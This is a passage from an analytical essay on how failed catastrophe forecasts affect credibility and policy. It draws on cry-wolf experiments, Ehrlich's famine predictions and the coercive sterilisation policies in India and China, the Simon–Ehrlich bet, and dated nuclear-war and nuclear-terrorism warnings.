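The tornado studies allow for a moderate cry-wolf effect, at least in some places, but they are hard to reconcile with a collapse of trust. After decades in which most warnings were false, people surveyed by Lim and colleagues still thought that about 65% of tornado alerts gave accurate information.

### An experiment with icy roads

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment that varied the number of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. In a game, 354 psychology students played a company that keeps a town's roads clear of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night. Leaving them unsalted cost nothing unless the temperature fell below freezing, when the company paid a $5,000 penalty. Salting therefore minimized the expected cost whenever the chance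 of freezing was at least 20%.

Most students received advice from a computer aid, and the researchers varied how readily it recommended salting. The game had 60 nights, and temperatures fell below freezing on 18 of them.

| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Times it advised salting | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights it missed | Cost of always following it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
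| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | $70,000 |

In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment with students, even the best possible weather advice was wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. Adding nine more false alarms made the students trust the forecasts less, follow the advice less and lose more money, according to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). LeClerc and Joslyn called this a moderate cry-wolf effect.

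But slightly reducing false alarms below the best level did not make students follow the advice more or decide better. The students with the fewest false alarms, whose aid failed to warn them of most of the freezing nights, made worse decisions. Because the experiment also found that adding unnecessary false alarms does harm, later papers can cite it for opposite conclusions, and Lim and colleagues cite it for both in one article.

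Students followed the advice more often and made better decisions when they were told the chance of freezing, and this helped more than reducing false alarms. In an earlier version of the game, when the forecasts became less accurate, students who saw only a predicted temperature salted on 58% of the nights when they should have, down from 63%. Students who also saw a probability salted on 72% of those nights, up from 64%. People who see a probability are prepared for nights when nothing happens, so those nights do less to discredit the forecaster.

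The earlier game also showed that trust recovers slowly. Students who started with a run of inaccurate forecasts rated the better forecasts that followed an average of 2.4 out of 5 for trustworthiness, while those who saw the better forecasts first rated them 2.9.

Forecasts that fail to predict disasters can make people more cautious. In an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, described in Nautilus, people spent points on protection against extreme seasons over ten rounds. They bought less protection when forecasts often raised false alarms than when forecasts were accurate. They bought more when forecasts often missed extreme seasons, whether or not there was a warning, because they no longer believed a forecast of safety.

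### When a single forecast turns out wrong

The road-salting game and the tornado studies involve long series of warnings. A warning of global catastrophe may have only one date, so experiments in which people judge a forecaster after a single outcome match it more closely in some ways.

In the first experiment in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (2018), Jenkins, Harris and Lark asked 291 people to imagine an erupting volcano. A volcanologist told some of them that lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 kilometres, told others that there was a "20% likelihood" of it, and gave the rest both the word and the number. The participants rated how knowledgeable the volcanologist seemed and how much they trusted the information. They then learned that the lava had gone further than 3.5 kilometres, and rated the volcanologist again.

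The volcanologist's ratings fell in every group, though the forecast had given this outcome a one-in-five chance. They fell most when the volcanologist had said "unlikely" and least when the forecast was just a number. They fell further when the number followed the word in brackets than when it was given alone. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that people tend to take "unlikely" to mean that something will not happen. In earlier studies, people asked to complete a sentence about how far a flood was "unlikely" to reach often chose a distance beyond any in the data they were shown.

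This experiment alone doesn't show that people who warn of catastrophe should use numbers, because it tested what happens when an event the forecaster called improbable occurs, whereas a missed date means that a predicted event didn't occur. Collins and Mandel (2019) tested both kinds of outcome in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*. They ran two experiments, with 258 and 601 people, in which participants imagined a financial adviser who said that a stock was unlikely or likely to rise substantially, or who gave a probability instead (about 20% or 70% in the first experiment, 25% or 75% in the second). The participants imagined following the advice and then learned what the stock had done.

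| Forecast that the stock would rise | If the stock rose | If the stock fell |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely", or about 20–25% | Adviser who used numbers was more credible | Adviser who used words was more credible |
| "Likely", or about 70–75% | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The top left cell repeats the result of Jenkins and colleagues. A missed date belongs in the right-hand column, where numerical probabilities gave the adviser no advantage. If a forecaster predicts a likely catastrophe by 2030 and it does not happen, having said "75%" rather than "likely" probably makes little difference to the forecaster's reputation. In an earlier paper, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, Jenkins and colleagues similarly found that numbers protected a forecaster only if the stated probability was low.

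Collins and Mandel found that when a predicted event didn't happen, people gave less credit to a low numerical probability, such as "a 20% chance", than to a plain "unlikely". This is a problem for careful forecasters, because someone who gives a catastrophe a 20% chance of happening by 2030 thinks it probably won't, and should gain a little credit when it doesn't. Their explanation is that "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, while "a 20% chance" draws attention to the possibility that it will. People seem to infer advice from the wording and then judge whether the advice was good. In the second experiment, the numerical accuracy of the forecast had almost no relation to credibility once Collins and Mandel allowed for how clear the implied advice was and whether it had worked.

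The wording also affected credibility much less than the outcome did. In the second experiment, advisers who were right averaged 5.5 for credibility, and those who were wrong averaged 2.6. Both papers used imaginary forecasters, and people may judge a scientist with a known record differently.

### Confident advisers

A forecaster who sounds certain can gain followers before the outcome is known, but may lose more of them if the forecast fails. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested this with courtroom witnesses in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007). Witnesses lost more credibility for an error if they had been confident about the mistaken detail than if they had been unsure of it. After an error, a less confident witness could seem more believable than a more confident one.

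Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found a similar penalty for advisers in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013). People gave low ratings to advisers who had been confident and wrong. But when information about past accuracy was missing or cost money, confident advisers were more persuasive whether or not they were accurate, and people were less interested in paying to check their records.

Audiences often can't check a dated warning for years, so a confident warner may attract money and members long before facing any penalty for being wrong. This may partly explain why movements keep choosing bold dates. It also means that the people who made the warning famous by exaggerating it will fail most visibly.

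There is some evidence that admitting uncertainty reduces the damage. Jenkins and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic in which forecasters estimated the risk of a terrorist attack and events then went against their estimates. People put less blame on a forecaster who had given a range of probabilities than on one who had given a single figure. In later experiments, however, Jenkins and colleagues found that ranges and single figures held up about equally well.

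### A warning of global catastrophe

None of these studies tested a warning of global catastrophe, although a separate experiment varied the predicted arrival date of AI. Tornado warnings differ from warnings of global catastrophe in several ways, and most of the differences suggest that a missed date will damage credibility more than a false tornado alarm does.

Tornado forecasters issue warnings often, and about a quarter of them come true. Even people in a county where every warning has been false will see news of tornadoes elsewhere. A movement that warns of the end of civilisation has no successes to show. It is more like the dam siren in Carnation, which had never sounded for a real flood, although the movement's false alarm would come from mistaken judgement rather than a faulty switch. The movement can partly make up for this lack of successes by forecasting smaller events that should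 come first, which people can check.

Heeding a tornado warning also takes little time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under warnings between 1996 and 2004, which is less than an hour per person. In 2007 the Weather Service began to warn smaller areas, which was expected to cut that time by more than two-thirds. Precautions against a global catastrophe, by contrast, may cost billions of dollars or hold back an industry for years, and the people who bear those losses will want to know what the precautions achieved.

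People sometimes forgive a false alarm despite its high costs. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* gives the example of an evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, in 1976–77. No eruption followed, but people later judged the evacuation justified, while the failures to warn of eruptions at Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019 drew lasting criticism. When the predicted danger is something nobody has yet seen, unlike a volcano, a missed date leaves more room to argue that there was nothing to fear.

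The Weather Service also begins with a great deal of trust, since it is an official body that people use every day. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, whatever the actual ratio. A new movement led by little-known researchers starts without that trust. Its listeners have little confidence in it to begin with and even less after a miss, so it loses its audience sooner, even if everyone reasons correctly.

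Perhaps the largest difference between tornado warnings and predictions of catastrophe is that nobody publicizes a false tornado alarm. The Weather Service does not announce its false alarms, and it has no rival with an interest in doing so. That may be why people in the Southeast estimate the false alarm ratio at less than half its true value. A predicted catastrophe has opponents who remember the date, and newspapers will report that it has passed, as they did on January 1, 2000, after the warnings about Y2K. If tornado warnings keep their audience partly because people do not notice how often they fail, a risk movement cannot count on the same tolerance.

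The findings about reasons and advice are more likely to carry over to risk movements. Many people distinguish a warning that was reasonable at the time from one that had no good cause, so a movement that published its evidence beforehand gives fair-minded listeners a reason to excuse the miss. The paper on eruption forecasts argues that people stop complying soonest when they treat each alert as a yes-or-no prediction, and recommends presenting alerts as signs of raised risk.

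## How policy followed a failed forecast: the famines predicted for the 1970s

In the late 1960s many scientists and officials expected poor countries to run out of food within about a decade. Famine on that scale never came, but governments still adopted drastic measures against population growth, and some kept them long after the predicted dates.

### What the books predicted

In *Famine 1975!*, the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, argued that several countries would be in crisis by 1975 and that the United States would have to choose which of them to feed. They got the date by adjusting a US Department of Agriculture projection that by 1984 poor countries would need more food aid than America could give away. The brothers assumed slightly faster population growth and arrived at 1975, according to a 1970s radio broadcast held by LLILAS Benson, the Latin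 American library of the University of Texas. A small adjustment could move the date by nine years because the need for aid is the difference between two much larger quantities, the food a country eats and the food it grows.

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, made a bolder forecast. On the first page of *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. He attached no condition to this prediction, although he plainly hoped it would make people act. He thought at least 3.5 million people were already starving to death each year. Even 200 million deaths over the decade would average 20 million a year, nearly six times as many.

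The rest of the book is less definite. Ehrlich wrote in the first chapter that if the pessimists were right, massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's", and that most of the evidence so far favoured the pessimists. His earlier article, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), gave the period as 1970 to 1985. The book also included three scenarios. He called them possibilities, not predictions, but added that they showed the kinds of disasters that would occur. In the most optimistic one, up to half a billion people starve. Ehrlich was wrong whether the deadline is the end of 1979, as a critic could fairly argue, or 1985, as a defender could.

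Others hedged more. C. P. Snow, who had given the ten-year nuclear warning in 1960, warned about hunger in 1968. Time's *A State of Siege* (1968) quotes him as saying that the danger might arrive "perhaps in ten years".

### How many people died

Our World in Data's famine dataset, compiled by Joe Hasell and Max Roser, gives roughly these totals:

| Decade | Deaths in famines | Where most of them died |
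|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8–9 million | China, from 1959 |
| 1960s | 16–17 million | China, until about 1961 |
| 1970s | 3–4 million | Cambodia, Bangladesh, Ethiopia |
| 1980s | 1–2 million | Ethiopia, Sudan, Mozambique |

So famines in the 1970s killed perhaps a fiftieth of the lowest number that "hundreds of millions" could mean. The world's death rate fell, although Ehrlich had said it was bound to rise. However, the dataset leaves out the many people who died of chronic undernourishment outside a recognised famine, so its figures cannot be compared with Ehrlich's 3.5 million a year.

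The worst famine in the table had ended several years before either book appeared. It followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise China quickly, and its main cause was government policy. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to more than 40 million. People outside China did not learn its scale until the 1980s, and the Western writers predicting the greatest famine in history had largely missed it.

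The same is true of several famines in the 1970s. Cambodians starved under the Khmer Rouge. In Ethiopia, the imperial government concealed the famine of 1972–74 and did little about it. In Bangladesh, floods in 1974 put farm labourers out of work and helped push up the price of rice, and the United States delayed food aid because Bangladesh had sold jute goods to Cuba. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974 than in the years just before and after. Labourers died because they could not afford food. A forecast based on food per person could not have identified 1974 as a dangerous year.

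### Why the food did not run out

Ehrlich was nearly right about population growth. He used a doubling time of 37 years, and the world took about 43 years to go from 3.5 billion people in 1968 to 7 billion in 2011. Slower population growth therefore cannot explain why so few people starved in the 1970s. Birth rates were already falling in many countries, but fewer births in 1975 would have reduced grain consumption very little by 1979.

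Over a longer period the fall in birth rates mattered a great deal. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to past population growth and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) revisited the prediction a month before that date passed. The curve put the population in year *t* at about 179 billion divided by (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99. For 1980 that gives 4.0 billion, below the actual 4.4 billion, so anyone checking the curve that year would have thought it was, if anything, too optimistic. For 2000 it gives 6.9 billion, when the true figure was 6.1 billion, and for 2020 it gives almost 27 billion, when the true figure was just under 8 billion.

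The famine forecasters were wrong mainly about food. Ehrlich quoted Raymond Ewell, an expert on India, who could not see how the country would feed 200 million more people by 1980. India added about 175 million people and fed them, though many of them badly. Ehrlich also quoted Louis Bean, who thought India's grain harvest of 93–95 million tons was at its limit. Bean gave two-to-one odds that it would stay between 88 and 96 million for the next two or three years. The next harvest was about 94 million tonnes, but the following two were about 99 and 108 million.

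New varieties of wheat and rice were a large part of the reason the forecast failed. Their short, stiff stems let farmers use more fertiliser without the stalks collapsing under the weight of the grain. India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest more than doubled between 1966–67 and 1970–71. Ehrlich called the new seeds a hopeful sign but said that nobody could yet judge their potential. That was true in 1968, and it should have made him less sure that famine was unavoidable.

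Trade and aid helped feed people when harvests were poor. In 1966, after two failed monsoons, the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India. When drought struck the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1972–73, the state government employed millions of people on public works so that they could buy food. Far fewer people died than in earlier droughts of similar severity.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, argues that the usual story, in which new crops saved the world from a looming famine, is a myth. He is right that the crops' success does not prove that hundreds of millions would have died without them, because governments could instead have planted more land, imported more grain or drawn on stocks. But India would have been much more vulnerable to the 1972 drought if its harvests had still been at their 1966 level. The new crops probably prevented a good deal of hunger,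 and perhaps some famine, but even without them far fewer people would probably have died than Ehrlich forecast.

Ehrlich couldn't claim that his warning had averted the catastrophe, since he had said that crash programmes would not be enough. India had also ordered the seed and changed its farm policy, partly under American pressure, before either book came out, so any credit belongs to people who had raised the alarm earlier.

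### The years when the forecast seemed right

As 1975 approached, events gave readers of the Paddocks' book more reason to believe its forecast. Poor harvests and huge Soviet purchases of grain more than doubled the world price of wheat between 1972 and 1974. *What to Do*, a Time report from that crisis, described rising death rates in ten countries south of the Sahara and in some rural parts of India and Central America.

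The shortage had causes that a theory of overpopulation did not predict. *Fear of Trying* (Berg, 1975), a World Bank draft answering the pessimists, pointed to farmland that exporting countries had left idle because a few years earlier they had more wheat than they could sell. When prices rose, their farmers planted more.

William Paddock had by then stopped relying on the date. In January 1970, five years before the famines were due, he told a Rotary Club that they would come "sooner or later" and were "absolutely inevitable" (*World Faces Big Famine, Expert Says*, The Milwaukee Journal, 1970). The brothers reissued their book as *Time of famines* (Paddock and Paddock, 1976), with a new introduction and no year in the title.

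### Policies that came before the date

Western fears about population were a generation old when Ehrlich wrote. *The Post War Intellectual Roots of the Population Bomb* (Desrochers and Hoffbauer 2009) traces them to two 1948 best-sellers, Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet* and William Vogt's *Road to Survival*. India started a national family planning programme in 1952.

From 1965, President Lyndon Johnson released wheat to India a little at a time, to press its government to do more for farming and birth control. In 1967 Congress set aside $35 million for family planning abroad, and by the early 1970s it was spending more than $100 million a year. Johnson and Congress acted partly out of a fear of famine that did not depend on Ehrlich's warnings.

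The Paddocks proposed the policy that followed most directly from a famine forecast. They wanted the United States to distribute food by triage, the method army doctors use to sort the wounded when they cannot treat everyone. In their view, countries such as Libya would manage without help and Pakistan could be saved, but India, Egypt and Haiti could not be saved and should get nothing. Ehrlich saw "no rational choice" except some form of this plan.

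Triage requires a much more accurate forecast than a general warning does. A mistaken warning of food shortages leads the world to buy grain it doesn't need. If a government stops feeding India because it wrongly believes India is doomed, people die, and their deaths make the forecast appear correct. Partridge (1980), in *On the Survival of People and Nations*, also argued that countries are unlike wounded soldiers because their prospects can change completely. The Paddocks had praised Ferdinand Marcos, who soon made himself dictator of the Philippines, and despaired of Egypt's leadership under Nasser, who died in 1970. Partridge rejected triage, but he still thought in 1980, five years after the forecast's date, that there would soon be far more hungry people than anyone could feed.

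*The Ethics of Triage*, on Religion Online, discusses an October 1974 report in which a House subcommittee asked whether Americans might one day face a choice about triage. No American government adopted it. India's ambassador called such ideas "pernicious, inhuman doctrines", according to a March 1975 newspaper article in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Robert McNamara, president of the World Bank, objected that nations do not die and that the world could still grow more food.

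### India and China

In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, suspended civil liberties and jailed opponents. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilisation one of his main causes. Officials had quotas to meet. *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) recounts that some withheld pay, licences or ration cards from people who refused the operation. In some places police rounded men up.

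The Shah Commission, which later investigated the emergency, counted 2.6 million sterilisations in 1975–76 and 8.1 million in 1976–77, when the central government's target was 4.3 million. It recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. Voters voted Gandhi out in March 1977, and the number of sterilisations fell below a million in the following year.

Demsas observes that the policies Ehrlich advocated took effect even though the famine never happened. After an Indian minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, proposed sterilising every man with three or more children, Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed India to go ahead and should have sent helicopters, doctors and surgical instruments. He called this "coercion in a good cause".

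The same passage is evidence that he did not give India the idea, since he was endorsing an Indian minister's proposal. India had also promoted family planning for more than twenty years, including through targets and cash payments for sterilisation, before the emergency let officials use force. In 1974 its health minister, Karan Singh, told a United Nations conference that development was the best contraceptive. He reversed his position in 1976, when the harvest had improved and Gandhi's opponents were in prison, so the change in political power explains the timing better than fear of famine does.

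The forecasts probably made it easier for foreigners to approve of India's family planning policy, because a lender who thinks the alternative is mass starvation will tolerate a great deal. McNamara, who had rejected triage, visited India in November 1976 and praised its leaders' determination on family planning, as the historian Matthew Connelly recounts in *Fatal Misconception* (2008).

China's one-child policy has a weaker connection to the famine books. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces the policy partly to Song Jian, a missile scientist who came across European work on the mathematics of population control during a trip in 1978. That work was related to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome that used computer models to project a collapse of population and industry. Song's team treated population as a system to be steered, like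 a rocket. They calculated that if Chinese women went on having three children each, China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080. In an open letter of September 1980, the leadership called on couples to have only one child.

Greenhalgh argues that engineers brought a Western forecast of catastrophe into Chinese policy, though not Ehrlich's forecast. Even that influence is disputed. Chinese officials were already promoting one-child families in 1979, before Song's team published its projections, and the leaders wanted fewer births so that income per person would rise quickly. Song may have supplied a scientific justification for a policy they had largely decided on. Fertility had also fallen by then, from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three at the end of the decade.

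| Policy | Started | Connection with the famine forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| American wheat for India tied to reforms | 1965 | Fear of famine was a main reason, but both books came later |
| American money for family planning abroad | Mid-1960s | One reason among several |
| Triage of food aid | Proposed in 1967 | Derived directly from a forecast, but not adopted |
| India's mass sterilisation | 1975 | Older programme and emergency powers; forecasts made foreign approval easier |
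| China's one-child policy | 1979–80 | Little direct connection; some influence from other Western models |

### A bet on metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would make resources cheaper, offered to bet against anyone who expected them to become scarcer. Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. The three chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, adjusted for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

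In 1980 Paul Ehrlich bet Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive in real terms by 1990. The world gained more than 800 million people in those ten years, but all five metals became cheaper. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07 in October 1990 to settle the bet.

Simon won partly because of the starting date. Prices were high in 1980 after a decade of shortages and inflation, and the price of tin crashed in 1985 when a producers' cartel collapsed. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 in *Luck or Skill?* (2010), and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy later compared the metals' prices with wages instead of other prices, and found that Simon would have won most of the periods because wages grew faster than metal prices. The first comparison shows whether metals became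 more expensive relative to other goods, and the second shows whether people had to work longer to buy them. Both rest on limited evidence, because ten-year periods that start a year apart share nine years.

The bet was a poor test of the famine forecast. Metal prices can rise while everyone has enough to eat, and famine can occur when food is relatively plentiful, as it did in Bangladesh. But unlike *The Population Bomb*, the bet had clear terms and a date on which the loser had to pay, and it did lasting damage to Ehrlich's reputation.

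### Zero Population Growth

In 1968 Ehrlich, Richard Bowers and Charles Remington founded Zero Population Growth, or ZPG (Nater, 2026, *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing*). The group campaigned for Americans to have smaller families. Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times. Ehrlich's book had sold over 2 million copies by 1971, according to the historian Derek Hoff (*A long fuse*, The Conversation). ZPG had more than 30,000 members in the early 1970s but lost most of them before the decade ended.

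Members began leaving well before the forecast could have failed, so the absence of famine cannot explain the first departures. The food crisis of 1973–74 was the best publicity the forecast ever had, but it did not bring back the growth of the early years.

A better explanation is that many members had got what they joined for. In 1972 American fertility fell below 2.1 children per woman, the level at which a population without immigration eventually stops growing. The Supreme Court gave unmarried people a right to contraception that same year and legalised abortion nationally in 1973. The population would still grow for decades because the large postwar generation was only starting to have children, but it is hard to recruit members with that argument.

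The group also made enemies. Some Black activists and feminists distrusted campaigns to control other people's births, and much of the left thought that poverty caused high birth rates, not the reverse. As American births fell, some activists turned to immigration, which divided the movement. Hoff wrote in The Conversation that the book's impact was "fleeting, and maybe even harmful to the population movement". Falling birth rates fit the timing best of these explanations, but the conflicts may explain why the group struggled to replace the people who left.

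ZPG survived all the same. It became Population Connection in 2002, and it still publishes today.

### Ehrlich's reputation

Ehrlich never accepted that he had been fundamentally wrong. In a 2009 article, he and his wife Anne, who co-wrote the book, said that "despite its flaws" the book was still a useful way of looking at the food and environmental crisis (Ehrlich and Ehrlich). They conceded that the scenarios had been far off, especially in their timing, and that they had underestimated the new crops. But they estimated that perhaps 300 million people had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968, and thought the book's worst flaw was that it was too optimistic.

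The figure of 300 million deaths does not make the forecast correct. It covers four decades instead of one and averages about 7 million deaths a year, whereas the book had predicted a sudden and enormous increase. It also includes deaths from disease among the undernourished, which were common long before 1968. But it does show that the optimists of 1968 had no reason to be satisfied with the world as it was.

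Ehrlich later argued that the world had fed itself by damaging the climate. In a line that Population Connection (2026) reprinted after his death, he said that humanity had not solved the population problem but had "financed it with a credit card issued by the atmosphere". This resembles the defence "right, but early", except that climate damage replaces famine as the catastrophe. Modern farming emits a lot of greenhouse gas, but the historian of science Naomi Oreskes writes in *Why is it so Hard to Talk About Population* (Prickly Paradigm Press) that population growth is not the main driver of climate change, which comes mostly from burning fossil fuels.

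Other scientists continued to honour Ehrlich. In 1990, the year he lost the bet, he won both a MacArthur fellowship and the Crafoord Prize, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awards in fields that the Nobel Prizes leave out. In a 2023 post quoted by The Spectator Australia, he answered critics by pointing to such honours and said he had made some mistakes but "no basic ones". He had earned the honours largely for his work on animal populations and on how plants and insects evolve together, so they are very little evidence that he understood Indian agriculture.

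Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, and appraisals of him divided in much the same way. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, presented him as a crusader who believed scientists had a duty to speak out. *Nature*'s obituary, reproduced by Dorling (2026) as *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, called him one of the century's most influential scientists but said that his overemphasis on population growth had influenced oppressive policies. Moss (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful*, contrasted his warnings with the very low birth rates that are now a concern in Japan, South Korea and China.

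In November the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that called Ehrlich a visionary. Demsas complained that it gave *The Population Bomb* a single paragraph, put "failed predictions" in quotation marks, and left out his support for forced sterilisation. A forecaster can therefore be wrong by a factor of fifty and still keep the respect of many colleagues for more than half a century, even though people who know only the forecast come to associate his name with false alarms.

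### Who paid for the error

Ehrlich ended his book by asking what would happen if he was wrong. He compared his advice to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe choice because a believer loses little if God does not exist. If there was no famine, he wrote, people would still be "better fed, better housed, and happier, thanks to our efforts."

That fairly describes the cost of offering contraceptives to people who want them, but it is badly wrong about the compulsory measures he also recommended. Under the earlier rule, protection is justified when the probability of the danger exceeds C/L. He had treated C, the cost of protection, as roughly zero, so almost any probability of famine would justify acting. But C was very high for men sterilised against their will, and they had no say in the calculation.

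Such policies also gain support that does not depend on the forecast. Once a health ministry has sterilisation targets, its officials earn promotion by meeting them. India gave up mass coercion in 1977, but it kept targets for years and sterilisation camps for much longer. It also turned mainly to operating on women. In November 2014 a surgeon in the state of Chhattisgarh operated on 83 women in a few hours, and more than a dozen women died after surgery at camps there that month. In 2016 the Supreme Court told the government to end the camps within three years.

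China's policy lasted longer still. Fertility fell below replacement in the early 1990s, and by then there was no longer a reason to fear runaway growth, but the government did not allow all couples a second child until 2016. Hundreds of thousands of people worked in the birth-planning system, and local governments depended on the fines. Most of the people who paid them had never heard of the Club of Rome. Chinese couples could not correct the error by voting out their government, as Indian voters had done after less than two years to the government that carried out the sterilisations.

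American aid for family planning also continued after the famine forecasts failed, with much better reason. It helped women who wanted fewer children or safer births, whether or not a famine was coming.

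## Nuclear war warnings and the rise and fall of public concern

Campaigners against nuclear weapons lost most of their audience twice, first in the mid-1960s and again as the Cold War ended. Several prominent people had warned of a nuclear explosion by dates that passed without one, but those dates do little to explain when people stopped listening.

### What the warners said

C. P. Snow gave one of the most definite warnings in 1960. *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2010), a political scientist's attack on nuclear alarm, quotes him as calling it a "certainty" that a bomb would go off "within, at the most, ten years" if the arms race continued and accelerated. Snow included accident, folly and madness as possible causes as well as deliberate war, so a single accidental explosion would have proved him right.

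A disarmament appeal printed in The Harvard Crimson the same year summarized the reasoning: "Dangers from repeated risks mount toward certainty." This is true, but the cumulative risk often rises slowly. At 1% a year, it takes 458 years to reach 99%, and reaching 99% in ten years would require a risk of about 37% a year.

Bertrand Russell set several deadlines. In a 1950 essay, quoted at length in Mueller's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (2018), he wrote that "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would collapse into barbarism after an enormous loss of population, or a single government would unite the world and control all the major weapons. As UnHerd (2021) pointed out, even the world government did not appear.

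Bertrand Russell's shortest deadline came during the Cuban missile crisis. On 22 October 1962 he told the press that people would probably all be dead "within a week", according to Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 64553* (2014). Two days later he wrote a text headed "You are to Die". It ends with the claim that "only protest gives a hope of life", according to Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 64562* (2001).

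The strategist Herman Kahn, who studied how to fight and survive a nuclear war, also warned that unless people thought harder about strategy, the world would not reach the year 2000, "and maybe not even the year 1965", without a cataclysm. A scientist quoted in a 1974 book on homemade bombs expected a deadly nuclear explosion every four or five years, which would have meant at least ten by now.

Most of the best-known warnings from around 1980 gave no date for a nuclear war. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards one. Jonathan Schell wrote in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that humanity would have to choose between extinction and disarmament, and he expected the choice to come soon. General John Hackett's *The Third World War: August 1985* named a month, but only as the setting for an imagined history.

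### Nuclear terrorism by 2014

After the attacks of September 2001, the most prominent dated warning was about nuclear terrorism. In *How to Stop Nuclear Terror* (2004), Graham Allison, a Harvard professor and former defence official, wrote that unless Washington changed course quickly, a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States was "more likely than not in the decade ahead". He repeated the forecast in a book that year and later gave the deadline as 2014.

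In *Nuclear Terrorism*, an article with the same title as his book, Allison (2018) explained why he had given a date. Referees had told him that officials would want to know how likely an attack was now, and one joked that Washington acts only on disasters that could happen "on their watch". He also bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that terrorists would set off a nuclear bomb by the end of 2014, and he lost.

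By 2018 he remembered the forecast as covering an attack "somewhere in the world", a broader claim than an attack on America. He still defended it, arguing that if a coin has a 51% chance of landing heads, one tail shows very little, and that it would take a lifetime of decades without an attack to prove him wrong. He then forecast at least a 51% chance of an attack somewhere by the end of 2024, and that date also passed without one.

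Allison was right about the first toss, but the evidence adds up faster than he suggested. Suppose a listener starts out thinking that Allison's estimate of 51% per decade and a sceptic's estimate of 5% are equally likely to be right. The listener's confidence in Allison's estimate should fall from 50% to 34% after one quiet decade and to 21% after two.

Allison had a better defence in the condition attached to his 2004 forecast, because governments did act. They removed all weapons-usable nuclear material from more than a dozen countries and shut down or converted more than 50 civilian research reactors, while American forces killed or captured most of the planners of the 2001 attacks. But he hadn't said beforehand how much action would be enough. The same defence doesn't work for his 2018 forecast, because he had reviewed all these measures before making it.

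Allison also wrote that it hardly mattered whether the chance was 51% or 15%, since the precautions cost little compared with the loss. This is a good argument for guarding uranium but a poor one for more drastic measures. Mueller points out that fear of nuclear weapons in the wrong hands helped build support for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which killed more people than the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

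| Warning | Predicted event | Deadline | Condition or exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 1950 | Ruinous war, or else a world government | End of 2000 | Unless something unforeseeable occurs |
| Snow, 1960 | A bomb going off, for any reason | End of 1970 | If the arms race continues and accelerates |
| Kahn, around 1960 | War | 2000, perhaps 1965 | Unless people think harder about strategy |
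| Russell, 1962 | War | One week | None |
| Allison, 2004 | Terrorist attack on America | 2014 | If governments do not change course |
| Allison, 2018 | Terrorist attack anywhere | End of 2024 | None |

### Two waves of protest

The first mass campaigns grew out of fear of fallout from weapons tests as much as fear of war. Americans founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957, and the British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) followed a few months later. CND's Easter marches drew tens of thousands of people in the early 1960s.

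In early 1962 the physicist Leo Szilard toured nine American colleges and universities to find out whether a new political movement "would take off the ground". In *Are We on the Road to War?*, Szilard (1962) asked supporters to consider giving 2% of their income to election campaigns. The lobby he founded that year, the Council for a Livable World, still exists.

Concern then fell very quickly. Mueller counted articles on nuclear subjects in an index of American magazines:

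| Period | Articles a year |
|---|---|
| 1961–63 | Over 400 |
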